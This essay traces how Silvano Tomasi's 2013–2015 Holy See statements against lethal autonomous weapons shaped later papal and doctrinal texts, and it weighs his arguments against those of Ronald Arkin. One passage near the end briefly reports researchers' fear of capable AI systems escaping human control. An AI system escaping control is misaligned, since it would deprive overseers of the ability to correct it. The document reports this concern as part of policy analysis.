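# How Silvano Tomasi's case against autonomous weapons shaped later Vatican positions

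## What Tomasi argued in Geneva, 2013–2015

Silvano Tomasi, then an archbishop, represented the Holy See at the United Nations in Geneva from 10 June 2003 to 13 February 2016. The Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, conducts diplomacy much as a state does. Tomasi specialized in migration. The Holy See Press Office's *TOMASI Card. Silvano Maria, C.S* lists his doctorate in sociology from Fordham University, his role as founding director of the Center for Migration Studies, and his first diplomatic posting, in Ethiopia and Eritrea, in 1996. Pope Francis made him a cardinal in November 2020.

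In Tomasi's last years in Geneva, governments began to debate lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have no agreed legal definition of these weapons. Crux's *Vatican official: prohibit killer robots now before they become reality* (2018) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's broad definition, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. The land mine was the first autonomous weapon under that definition.

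The debate took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty through which states discuss, restrict or prohibit particular weapons. It had 117 states parties in 2013, according to Just Security's *Introduction to the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones*. The Holy See is only an observer at the United Nations, but it is a party to the CCW, so its envoy can speak, submit papers and join or block the consensus that decisions require. In a passage quoted by America magazine, Tomasi called the Holy See's method "soft power" because it has no army or economy to bargain with and has to persuade.

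A permanent observer speaks to inform other governments of the Holy See's position, not to instruct Catholics. Catholics receive instruction from encyclicals, papal letters that rank among the most authoritative forms of ordinary Catholic teaching. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, writes that as a Catholic he must receive an encyclical with reverence and cannot treat it as "just another op-ed." Catholics do not owe the same reverence to a statement at a weapons conference. Tomasi also had no papal text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to repeat. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2021), in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a collection of the Geneva mission's documents with essays on them, note that Catholic social teaching had not yet addressed these weapons, though its general principles applied.

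### Four statements

Tomasi first raised the subject of autonomous weapons on 14 November 2013, in one paragraph of his statement to the CCW's annual meeting. He said the gravest problem was that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgements over life and death, respect human rights or comply with the principle of humanity. He backed a French proposal for talks on the subject, and the next day the states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts.

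The rest of the speech concerned armed drones. Abi Ghanem, the mission's attaché for disarmament, explained that autonomous weapons would get their own meeting in 2014, whereas drones were already killing people. Several of Tomasi's later arguments first appear in this speech, applied to remotely piloted aircraft. They include the questions of who answers for a violation when the operator sits thousands of miles away, and whether a war with little risk on one side becomes more attractive to start. Another is the contrast between a person and an automated system, which follows its programming and lacks "an innate capacity to tell right from wrong".

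Tomasi made his fullest case on 13 May 2014, the first day of a four-day meeting of experts on LAWS attended by 86 governments. *Archbishop Tomasi* (Vatican Radio, 2014) reproduces the whole speech. In it, Tomasi argued that well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists the Holy See among five states that explicitly called for a ban during the meeting, with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. The prepared speech does not explicitly call for a ban, but Tomasi pointed to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, a pre-emptive ban from 1995, and urged states to act before the technology progressed and spread.

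Six months later he returned to the topic briefly. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) asked governments to renew the mandate and to keep an official record of the statements and documents. He warned that a purely military view would be "artificially reductive", then turned to explosive weapons in cities and, again, to drones. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes stark divisions, but the states agreed to meet again on 13–17 April 2015.

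At that meeting Tomasi set out seven considerations, which Vatican Radio printed in full:

1. People who hand powers to machines should take care not to end up as slaves of their own inventions. He called this test "anthropological coherence".
2. Replacing human fighters with machines removes the encounter between persons that awakens conscience.
3. Applying a norm to a particular case takes prudence, which does not translate easily into algorithms.
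4. Armed robots fascinate, and armies may want them out of a desire for omnipotence more than for a just defence.
5. Autonomous weapons make it easy to evade responsibility.
6. Nobody can entirely predict what such machines will do.
7. Rich countries will gain most, and an arms race will drain money from health and education.

He closed by proposing something he had not spelled out in the earlier speeches, a ban on lethal robotic weapons that can escape effective human control. The proposal did not target autonomy as such, and in a longer paper dated 16 April the mission added that the ban should also cover merely automatic weapons if their operators could lose control of them. The mission defined an autonomous weapon more narrowly than the Red Cross did, as a system able to innovate by adopting behaviour that its user had neither foreseen nor prescribed.

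This test differs from the one Tomasi set in May 2014, when he said that meaningful human intervention must always be present in decisions over life and death. An air-defence gun that picks its own targets while an operator stands by to stop it fails the 2014 test, but it might pass the 2015 one if the operator can stop it in time. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur who wrote the essays in the mission's volume, warned that the operator often could not, and that supervision may amount to watching the damage after the machine has done it.

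### The arguments and their premises

Tomasi's central argument was that a machine cannot properly decide to kill, however sophisticated its software, because such decisions call for human qualities such as compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". In 2014 he supported the claim that these qualities cannot be replaced or programmed mainly by saying that moral reasoning is more than a collection of algorithms, which restates the claim.

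The 2015 texts make a stronger argument by drawing on prudence, which in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular, contingent situations. The mission's paper compares the soldier with a judge, who has to decide what the facts amount to, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between norms and interpret vague terms. A judge must also occasionally break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. Lambert gives the battlefield example of a fighter who is surrendering but still harmlessly holding a gun.

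This argument is strongest against software that executes rules somebody wrote down. Systems that learn from examples don't need such a list, and current language models routinely interpret vague instructions in context. The mission did consider learning machines, but said it could not see how to determine which past situations a machine should remember as a basis for future conduct. That is a real difficulty for whoever trains the machine, but it does not show that no machine could acquire the skill.

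In the same 2014 speech, Tomasi also argued that a program's compliance with the two main rules of international humanitarian law, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the death of another. Those rules are distinction, which means telling combatants from civilians, and proportionality, which means weighing civilian harm against military gain. The mission's paper adds that a robotic weapon could respect both rules and still terrorise everyone living beneath it, as the siren of the Stuka dive-bomber and the drone of the V1 did in the Second World War. In 2015 Tomasi also observed that people had sometimes used just war theory, the tradition that sets moral conditions for war, to defend immoral conflicts, so passing a recognised test could not settle whether such weapons were acceptable.

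The mission explained what human involvement should contribute by appealing to Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who held that meeting another person's face awakens moral consciousness and responsibility. It concluded that a soldier on the spot can notice suffering, be moved by it and perhaps reopen a dialogue. A machine programmed to detect emotions could imitate this, but it would not have empathy in the mission's sense, which means sharing the other's burden.

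An obvious objection is that a bomber crew at high altitude sees no faces either, and Lambert concedes this. He writes that a napalm attack from a low-flying jet respects human dignity no more than an attack by robots does. He therefore bases his criticism on the attacker's side of the act, which loses its human content and has no person responsible for it, rather than on the indignity of being killed by a machine.

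Tomasi changed his argument about responsibility within a year. In 2014 he spoke of an "accountability vacuum" that would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for violations. In 2015 he accepted that responsibility clearly lies with the authority that puts the machine into action. He now objected that this authority could always excuse itself by blaming bugs, technical failures or scrambled communications, and that such impunity would encourage the use of the weapons.

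Tomasi's 2015 claim is stronger than his 2014 one. *Warfare* (2026), a paper on the subject, describes the common worry that a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires. It gives the usual answer that a human operator still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. This answer weakens the 2014 claim but not the 2015 one, because a court may know whom to charge and still fail to convict.

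Tomasi also argued that nothing in the robotics of the day corresponded easily to an intention. This matters for the principle of double effect, which deals with acts that have both good and bad consequences, such as bombing an arms depot when the blast will also kill people living nearby. The principle allows such an act only if, among other conditions, the person acting intends the good result and not the harm. A defender of LAWS can reply that the commander's intention is enough. That is plausible when the commander knows the target. When the machine chooses the target, the commander intended only to strike whatever in the area fitted a description, so the principle is much harder to apply to the particular strike that killed someone.

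Tomasi also made two arguments about how these weapons would affect politics between states. He called it "understandable and legitimate" for a country to limit the risk to its own forces, but argued that if no soldiers come home dead, war has fewer consequences at home and governments have less reason to avoid hasty military action. He also argued that the weapons would spread. In 2014 he thought that small states and armed groups probably could not develop complex systems but would find them easy enough to copy, and he cited the history of weapons from crossbows to drones. By 2015 the mission was more worried about cheap civilian robots that terrorists could arm. Both arguments are reasonable, though Tomasi supported them with analogy rather than data. Neither is specific to autonomous weapons, since he had made both in 2013 against drones with human pilots.

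Tomasi did not argue from unpredictability until 2015. He said that users of an armed robot must have assurance that it will never do anything they have forbidden in advance, and that no program can give that assurance absolutely because of logical limits known from the theory of algorithms. He was probably thinking of results that go back to Alan Turing, which show that no general procedure can work out how every possible program will behave. But engineers can still prove things about a particular program if they keep it simple enough. Armies also can't give an absolute assurance about their missiles or recruits.

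The more modest claim that nobody can guarantee fully autonomous weapons will carry out their missions predictably is easier to defend. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the record of a Red Cross expert meeting in Geneva that March, includes this view from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, along with his view that testing the weapons for unanticipated circumstances is not viable. These are engineering judgements, so they could become outdated.

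### Frightened soldiers and lawful machines

When Tomasi dismissed the idea of programming an "ethical governor" into a weapon, he was answering Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the governor as a control module that stores the law of war and an operation's rules of engagement, and uses them to regulate a robot's decisions. Arkin's laboratory had tried a prototype in simulation. Arkin made his case at the Red Cross meeting and again at the CCW, in the technical session that opened on the afternoon of Tomasi's speech.

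Arkin starts from what he calls the dismal record of human soldiers. They commit atrocities out of revenge, fear, bad leadership, unclear orders and sometimes pleasure, and a century and a half of humanitarian law has not stopped them. A robot, he argues, need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger and need not force new information to fit an existing belief, the error that researchers blame for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It might even report the crimes of the humans beside it. *Warfare* cites research finding that as many as 45% of soldiers, and 60% of Marines, would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

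Arkin asked for a machine that would break the law less often than soldiers do in narrow, well-defined situations, not one with a full moral sense. He argued that if anyone can build such a machine, there may be a moral duty to use it. He thought it was attainable "but not soon and not easily", with target recognition among the hard problems, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime.

In his 2014 replies, Tomasi admitted that imperfect humans apply compassion imperfectly in the heat of war, but he cited studies of soldiers' experiences as evidence that people are innately averse to killing and that this aversion sometimes shows in acts of mercy. He also maintained that even lawful killing by a machine would lack what matters. In 2015 the mission addressed the example of the angry soldier directly, answering that an officer or soldier seriously trained in the law and in human values can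 do more than anyone to reduce the barbarity of a war. Lambert adds that preferring the machine means losing confidence in human beings, whom armies could educate instead.

This reply is weak as an argument about outcomes. The mission compares a well-trained soldier with a robot, while Arkin compares ordinary soldiers with a robot that does not yet exist. Neither comparison shows whether soldiers or robots would kill fewer civilians. Soldiers both show mercy and commit atrocities, and weighing the two would require evidence of how often each happens and under which conditions.

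More recent versions of the objection are more modest than Arkin's. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, published remarks that a former US servicemember gave in 2026 at a meeting of Nobel laureates at the papal summer residence. The speaker, who had operated Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile-defence system at 26, described soldiers as "sometimes tired, scared, angry", yet morally responsible for their lethal decisions. The speaker proposed using AI to help them. Ten or more models might generate scenarios that challenge a planning staff's assumptions, or one might speed up the search for evidence about a target. But the speaker said a system that simply answered yes or no on necessity, proportionality and distinction would be "highly problematic".

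That leaves the decision with a human, as Tomasi wanted. It also makes his demand harder to meet, because the speaker denies that a human in the loop is automatically a failsafe. Without training, certification, exercises and oversight, a state "has already delegated the decision to the machine", regardless of its policy. Tomasi had touched on this in 2013, when he asked that people who authorise drone strikes have proper training, good information and enough time. In his 2014 speech, he stressed human presence but said less about what makes it worth having.

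Albert raises a different objection in response to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical. He argues that protecting human dignity requires democratic societies to be ready to use AI responsibly in war, and that they should keep developing military AI with much stronger guardrails. Tomasi had heard a cruder version of this argument in 2014, that someone else will build the weapons if we do not. He answered that new weapons give their inventor only a temporary advantage. That is a fair warning to a country thinking of building them first, but it is little help to one whose enemy already has them.

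If engineers built the machine that Arkin hoped for, Tomasi's claims that software cannot distinguish civilians or weigh proportionality would be false, and so would much of his argument from unpredictability. The excuse of malfunction would be less convincing if the machine kept reliable records. His arguments about easier wars and proliferation would still hold, since they depend on political incentives, and a weapon with a clean legal record might be even easier to send into action. His appeals to Levinas and to intention depend on a view of what persons are, which better performance would not refute. His claim that legal compliance is not enough would also hold, because he framed it for exactly this case. But if the machine killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting additional deaths, and Tomasi did not say in any of the four statements whether he would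 accept them.

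## How his wording reached papal and doctrinal texts

Tomasi left Geneva in February 2016, but the Holy See kept using two sentences from his speech of 13 May 2014, which Vatican Radio published in full. One said that the human capacity for moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", and the other warned that autonomous weapons "may irreversibly alter the nature of warfare". Many opponents of these weapons hold both views, so a pope who shares them might not have got them from Tomasi. Shared wording is better evidence of his influence, particularly when several phrases from one speech appear together in another.

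Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, used neither sentence when he addressed the experts' meeting on 11 April 2016, but both reappeared two years later. Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* has the full text of his 2016 address. Jurkovič called for a preventive ban and said that peace depends on trust between nations. He also argued that sophisticated weapons do not protect anyone against terrorists who use rudimentary methods and are ready to die.

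### The sentence about algorithms

Jurkovič took up this sentence on 9 April 2018 at a meeting of government experts, which Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) covers. The Geneva mission repeated it on 4 August 2021, in a statement that National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021) quotes. Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, then put it into a papal text. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial intelligence, quotes part of it from Francis. The wording changed as follows:

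| Date | Speaker or text | What humans have | Comparison with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2014 | Tomasi | "human capacity for moral reasoning and ethical decision-making" | "more than simply a collection of algorithms" |
| 9 April 2018 | Jurkovič | "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making" | much more complex than a "collection of algorithms" |
| 4 August 2021 | Geneva mission | as in 2018 | "more than a complex collection of algorithms" |
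| 8 December 2023 | Francis | as in 2018 | "more than a complex collection of algorithms" |
| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et nova* | as in 2018 | none |

Most of the rewriting took place in Geneva. "Unique" probably came from another line of the 2014 speech, where Tomasi spoke of "our unique capacity for moral reasoning". In the same 2018 speech, Jurkovič said that no machine could replace, or be programmed with, the capacity to understand a situation and apply the right rule. In 2021 the mission added this point to the sentence about algorithms, saying that the capacity for moral judgement "cannot be replaced by, or programmed into, a machine". Tomasi had used almost the same pair of terms, "neither replaceable nor programmable", but about compassion and insight rather than moral judgement.

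Francis reproduced eighteen consecutive words of the 2021 statement from a weapons conference, too many for coincidence. He changed the ending, writing that the capacity "cannot be reduced to programming a machine". He gave no source for the sentence, and the sixteen notes to his message cite only the Second Vatican Council and his own earlier texts.

The word "complex" strengthens Tomasi's claim by ruling out the reply that a more elaborate program would succeed where a simple one fails. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, permanent observer in Geneva since 2023, made this explicit on 26 August 2024. Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) quotes him saying that no set of algorithms could replicate the capacity, "no matter how complex". The claim was now stronger than in 2014, but no better argued. In the written statement, the Holy See's footnote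 to the line cites the mission's own 2021 working paper, not Tomasi.

The purpose of the sentence also changed. Tomasi used it to show that a weapon's technical compliance with the law of war would not be enough, while Francis used it to conclude that humans must oversee weapons. *Antiqua et nova* omits the mention of algorithms and says that lethal autonomous weapon systems cause grave concern "because they lack" the human capacity for moral judgement, which it gives as the reason for Francis's call to prohibit their use. Francis had expressed his concern about the weapons and described the human capacity in separate sentences, so the "because" is new.

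Diplomats then took up the revised version. In a statement in New York on 25 September, the Holy See (2025) told other governments that LAWS raise grave concerns "because they lack" this same capacity. By March 2026, a Catholic journalist was presenting the passage simply as the Vatican's stance. Kosloski (2026) did so in *AI weapons should never be used in war, says Vatican*, when the United States government signed an agreement with OpenAI.

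### The sentence about warfare

In the opening of his 2014 speech, Tomasi said that the new technologies "would question the humanity of our societies". In his closing remarks, he said that developing weapons which remove the human actor from lethal decisions "may irreversibly alter the nature of warfare in a less humane direction". Jurkovič, or whoever drafted for him, combined the two passages in April 2018. According to Crux, Jurkovič said that LAWS "will provide the capacity of altering irreversibly the nature of warfare", making it more inhumane and "putting in question the humanity of our societies".

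On 22 November 2018 Jurkovič repeated the sentence with one change. Glatz, in *Vatican official*, quotes him as saying that warfare would become "more detached from human agency", where in April he had said "even more inhumane". The mission had been working towards this language for a year. The legal scholar Mauri, in a survey of the Geneva statements titled *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes Jurkovič as speaking in November 2017 of "the disappearance or concealment of the human agent", which he called a problem for the foundation of law as well as for ethics. CatholicPhilly reported that he repeated the point in March 2019, speaking of "removing human agency" from the moral equation.

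The change makes the warning harder to refute. The prediction that robots would make war more inhumane would be weaker if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. But they would still detach killing from human agency, because that is what makes them autonomous.

Francis (2020) used the November version in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Seventy-Fifth Meeting* of the UN General Assembly. His speech on 25 September 2020 was mostly about the pandemic, poverty and the decline of cooperation between states, but he also said that LAWS "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency".

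Tomasi's "may" had become "will provide the capacity" in 2018 and a plain statement of fact in 2020. This certainty is easier to justify for the part about human agency, which is close to a definition, than for "irreversibly". Land mines count as autonomous weapons under the Red Cross's definition, yet most states have renounced them by treaty, and Jurkovič himself cited that ban as a precedent in his November 2018 speech. A defender of Francis could answer that a treaty removes weapons from arsenals but not the knowledge of how to build them. Even so, irreversibility was still a forecast in 2020, and Tomasi had worded it as one.

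The 2020 message may contain the first papal mention of LAWS, but this is unproven. In his survey's section on Catholic teaching, Mauri quotes Francis in 2015 on the need to develop humanitarian law for new kinds of war, but quotes no pope on autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one survey. The message cites Francis's November 2019 address in Nagasaki, but the footnote mark comes after the words "new forms of military technology" and before the mention of LAWS, so the citation seems to support only the general phrase.

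In August 2021, as the National Catholic Register reported, the mission again treated an "irreversible alteration of the nature of warfare" as something that caution could still avoid, instead of asserting it outright. It said such a change would "compel all states to reassess their military capabilities", which recalls Tomasi's remark that the dehumanisation of war "compels all nations and societies to reassess their thinking".

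After that, there is little evidence that the Vatican reused the line. Catholic News Agency wrote in 2024 that the Holy See had questioned whether these weapons could irreversibly alter warfare, but its *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) contains nearly the same sentence, so the agency was repeating its own wording, which is not evidence of a new statement. The line does not appear in Francis's message for 2024 or in the passage on war in *Antiqua et nova*.

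### The passage on war in *Antiqua et nova*

*Antiqua et nova* is a joint note by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Their heads, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it on 28 January 2025 with two of their secretaries. Francis had approved the note and ordered its publication two weeks earlier. Under a 1990 instruction from the doctrinal department, documents it issues with the pope's express approval share in his ordinary teaching authority. The note therefore binds Catholics more than a speech in Geneva does, but it ranks below an encyclical.

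The six paragraphs on war begin with peace, which the departments, following Augustine, define as "the tranquility of order" and not merely the absence of war. They say that force alone cannot achieve peace and that the means of keeping it must never justify injustice. They grant that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and ensure security.

*Antiqua et Nova* first quotes Francis's view that remote control has dulled people's sense of the devastation weapons cause and of their responsibility for using them. It adds that autonomous weapons make war more viable, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. The weapons could also multiply beyond human oversight and set off a destabilising arms race. The document then argues that they lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and quotes Francis's statement to the G7 summit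 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

Tomasi had also said that the weapons would make war too easy and would spread. The departments make the same points in different words, and support the one about last resort with the Catechism. They leave out his "accountability vacuum", and the main text of the passage does not discuss whether a machine could obey the law of war. A few shared words do recur. Tomasi (2013) used the phrase "grave ethical concern" in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, and Francis used it ten years later in the line that the departments quote. Any diplomat might use that phrase, so it is very weak evidence of Tomasi's influence.

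The departments also discuss existential risk, which Tomasi did not mention in his May 2014 speech. They call it "a small step" from machines that kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers fear the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and say this danger "demands serious attention". They link the danger to the Second Vatican Council's 1965 call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude".

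Among autonomous weapons, swarms come closest to posing an extinction risk. In August 2021 the Geneva mission warned that swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones might misidentify targets in cities because they had been trained on too few examples. The National Catholic Register reported this warning alongside a 2020 paper in which Zachary Kallenborn, an expert on unmanned systems, argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. But a swarm that could devastate a city is still far from a danger to the human species. Researchers who fear extinction usually worry about highly capable systems that escape human control, whether or not they have built-in weapons. The departments treat the two dangers as continuous without explaining how the first leads to the second.

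They then turn to a concern they consider more pressing, people misusing the technology with malicious intent. They write that AI is an extension of human power and that past atrocities are reason enough for concern. They end by asking for a clear stand against all applications that inherently threaten life and dignity, and for the highest ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments. The request for scrutiny assumes that some military uses could pass.

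None of the fifteen notes to the passage names Tomasi or the Geneva mission. Seven cite Francis, and others cite Augustine, the Second Vatican Council, the Catechism and earlier popes. The only diplomatic text cited is the *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the Holy See's mission in New York. The departments quote its claim that LAWS "can never be morally responsible subjects". So the drafters in Rome did consult diplomatic statements, but they took Tomasi's adapted words from Francis and credited Francis for them.

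### Who wrote the words

Tomasi delivered the 2014 speech but may not have written it, and the later statements look like the work of an office that reused its old texts. In April 2016 Jurkovič urged states to stop LAWS from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare", and he repeated the line in November 2018.

The Reverend Antoine Abi Ghanem and his colleague Stefano Saldi are the two people in that office known by name. Abi Ghanem was already the mission's disarmament attaché under Tomasi in 2013. The two men later signed the editorial that opens the volume edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, which Mauri cites as a 2017 publication. Several lines of the editorial reappear in Jurkovič's speech of April 2018. Abi Ghanem and Saldi wrote that the idea of a war waged by agents without conscience or responsibility hides despair and "a dangerous lack of confidence in the human person",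 and Jurkovič said this in almost the same words. The two texts also share a warning about machines left to manage questions of life "rigidly or randomly", and a closing sentence on dialogue and the arms race.

The same volume reprints Tomasi's speech of May 2014. Whoever prepared the 2018 speech evidently drew on both texts, and their publication in one book best explains how Tomasi's sentences came back into use after Jurkovič did not use them in 2016. Abi Ghanem and Saldi are therefore the people most likely to have passed the sentences on, though no document names either of them as the writer of a speech given by Tomasi or Jurkovič.

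Some of the language around Tomasi's may come from Dominique Lambert, who wrote the volume's essays. Lambert wrote there that "a machine can never be a responsible subject". Jurkovič, closely following the editorial, told governments in November 2017 that a machine "cannot in any case become a truly morally responsible agent". In the message for 2024, Francis wrote that autonomous weapon systems "can never be morally responsible subjects", directly before the sentence about algorithms. Lambert's wording matches that line better than anything in Tomasi's 2014 speech does. But the similar wording is short and the idea is common, so it is much weaker evidence than eighteen identical words.

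Lambert also proposed a principle of "anthropological consistency", which closely resembles the "anthropological coherence" Tomasi had asked for in an April 2015 speech. Lambert may have advised the mission before that speech, or he may have taken the idea from it. His documented role is as an essayist in the mission's volume.

The texts from Geneva probably reached the pope through the Secretariat of State, which directs the Holy See's diplomats and also prepares documents for the pope. This is an inference from what the office does, because the drafting records of the 2020 and 2023 messages are not public.

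Tomasi may also have passed on his wording himself. After Geneva he worked at the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department concerned with peace, migration and justice, which put him close to people who advise the pope. But there is no evidence that he contributed to either papal message or to *Antiqua et nova*. If he had given his own sentences to the pope's drafters, Francis would probably have used the 2014 phrasing. Francis instead used "detaching it further from human agency", which follows a change Jurkovič made in 2018, and "a complex collection of algorithms", which matches the mission's 2021 statement. Both changes came after Tomasi left Geneva.

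## What later teaching drew from other sources

Two of Francis's messages share sentences with Tomasi's 2014 speech. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, his address to the G7 and Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also discuss AI or modern war. They overlap with Tomasi's views in places, but most of their reasoning comes from other sources.

### The Rome Call and algor-ethics

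On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body that works mainly on bioethics, launched a declaration of principles for AI. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed it for the academy, and Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's ministry for innovation also signed. Microsoft's Brad Smith said in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that signing affirmed the company's commitment to AI "with a clear focus on ethical issues". Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were absent, and predicted that critics would call the principles vague and hard to enforce.

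There are six principles:

1. Transparency: people must be able to get an explanation of how an AI system works.
2. Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings.
3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
4. Impartiality: AI systems must not create bias or act on it.
5. Reliability: they must work dependably.
6. Security and privacy: they must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

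The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) does not contain the words "weapon", "war" or "military". It mentions peace once, as something AI should help to "build and maintain", and its example of a high-risk technology is facial recognition. A reader could derive an objection to autonomous weapons from its general demand that AI "serve and protect human beings". But a weapon could satisfy most of its six principles as easily as a program that approves loans. A targeting system used to kill people could still be explainable, unbiased, reliable and secure, with a responsible officer in charge of it.

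The sponsors also promised to promote "algor-ethics", which they explain as "ethics by design": developers should build agreed ethical principles into an algorithm from the start, and politicians, UN agencies, researchers and non-governmental organisations should help to agree on them. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who advised Francis on AI and worked with the academy on the Rome Call, usually gets the credit for the term. Francis's notes to his G7 address, in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), trace his use of it to two speeches to audiences that did not work on disarmament. He gave one in November 2019 to a congress on the dignity of children in the digital world, and the other to the academy on the day of the signing.

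Algor-ethics applied to weapons would look much like Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module meant to make a robot obey the law of war. Tomasi dismissed that idea, so on this point algor-ethics is closer to the position he opposed than to his own. Francis avoided the conflict by treating weapons as a separate case. In his G7 speech, he praised algor-ethics as a way to moderate AI in general but asked governments to ban autonomous weapons.

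### *Fratelli Tutti* on war

Francis signed *Fratelli Tutti* on 3 October 2020, eight days after he told the UN General Assembly that LAWS irreversibly alter the nature of warfare. *Fratelli Tutti* (Francis, 2020) does not repeat that claim in its section on war, which names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and adds only the "enormous and growing possibilities offered by new technologies".

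Francis argued in no. 258 that governments easily find excuses for war, and that every war of recent decades has been "ostensibly 'justified'". The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allows military defence under rigorous conditions, but people stretch this right to cover even preventive attacks. Modern weapons may also have given war an uncontrollable power over great numbers of civilians. Francis concluded that the risks of war "will probably always be greater than its supposed benefits", which makes it "very difficult nowadays" to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

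Francis supported this conclusion in the next four paragraphs. He argued that in a connected world a local war sets off violence elsewhere, and spoke of a "world war fought piecemeal". He asked readers to look at war through the eyes of refugees, maimed children and survivors of atomic radiation. He also rejected nuclear deterrence as a basis for lasting peace, and proposed moving military spending into a global fund against hunger.

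Autonomous weapons fit this argument badly, though they could count among the "new technologies". Francis worried about destruction on a scale that nobody can contain, whereas defenders of LAWS usually argue that they might be more precise. A small armed robot that kills one person at a time raises Tomasi's question about who decided to kill, but it does not by itself make war more destructive.

In *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis quoted John XXIII, who wrote in 1963 that it no longer made sense to treat war as a way to repair a violation of justice. He took most of his case against deterrence from his own 2017 message to the conference negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. Christiansen (2020), in *Fratelli Tutti and the Responsibility to Protect*, described the encyclical as the latest in a series of statements in which popes doubted just-war thinking because so many civilians die. That series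 began long before the Geneva debates on autonomous weapons.

Much of the criticism concerned footnote 242, where Francis wrote that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's concept of just war. Daniel Cosacchi, a theologian quoted in Crux's *In new encyclical, pope questions usefulness of Church’s just war doctrine* (2020), saw this as a more drastic change than a warning about modern weapons. First Things' *Just War and Fratelli Tutti* complained that Francis had not developed the point. Providence's *Pope Francis and the Problem of War in Fratelli Tutti* (2020) objected that Augustine never drew up the "rational criteria" Francis was setting aside. This is a fair complaint about the footnote, but it does little to weaken the argument in no. 258, which concerns the effects of war today rather than who devised the criteria.

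### The G7 address

Francis spoke to the G7 leaders in southern Italy on 14 June 2024. He called AI a tool, but said it differs from a simple tool such as a knife because it can adapt to its task and make choices independently of the person using it.

Francis then distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using "well-defined criteria" or "statistical inferences". Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Francis described a decision as the more strategic element of a choice, one that demands "a practical evaluation". He explained this evaluation by pointing to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom, and in part to the wisdom of the Bible. He concluded that decisions must always stay with people, and that human dignity depends on "proper human control" over AI programs' choices.

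Applying this to war, he said it was urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to greater human control. He added that no machine should ever "choose" to take a human life. By his own account machines can choose but cannot decide, so he was ruling out even the technical choice, where a weapon picks its own target without anyone deciding that the person should die.

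A defender of the weapons would answer that the commander made the decision by launching them, and that the machine only chose within limits he had set. Francis's distinction does not settle this, because he did not say how specific a human decision must be. The machine has little to choose if the order is to destroy one particular tank, but it makes nearly every choice if the order is to attack any tank found in a province over the next month.

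His account of the technology included statistical inference, so he covered systems that learn from examples, which Tomasi's argument about written rules did not cover well. But he also said that generative AI develops no new analyses and only repeats what it finds, a description that has become inaccurate.

Francis's better example comes from the courts, where some judges use software to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, based on categories such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objected that people keep developing and "are capable of surprising us by their actions", which he said a machine cannot take into account. The same objection would apply to a weapon that attacks everyone who fits a profile, including someone about to surrender. But human judges and soldiers also have to predict behaviour, so the example shows the danger of trusting predictions more clearly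 than it shows a difference between people and machines.

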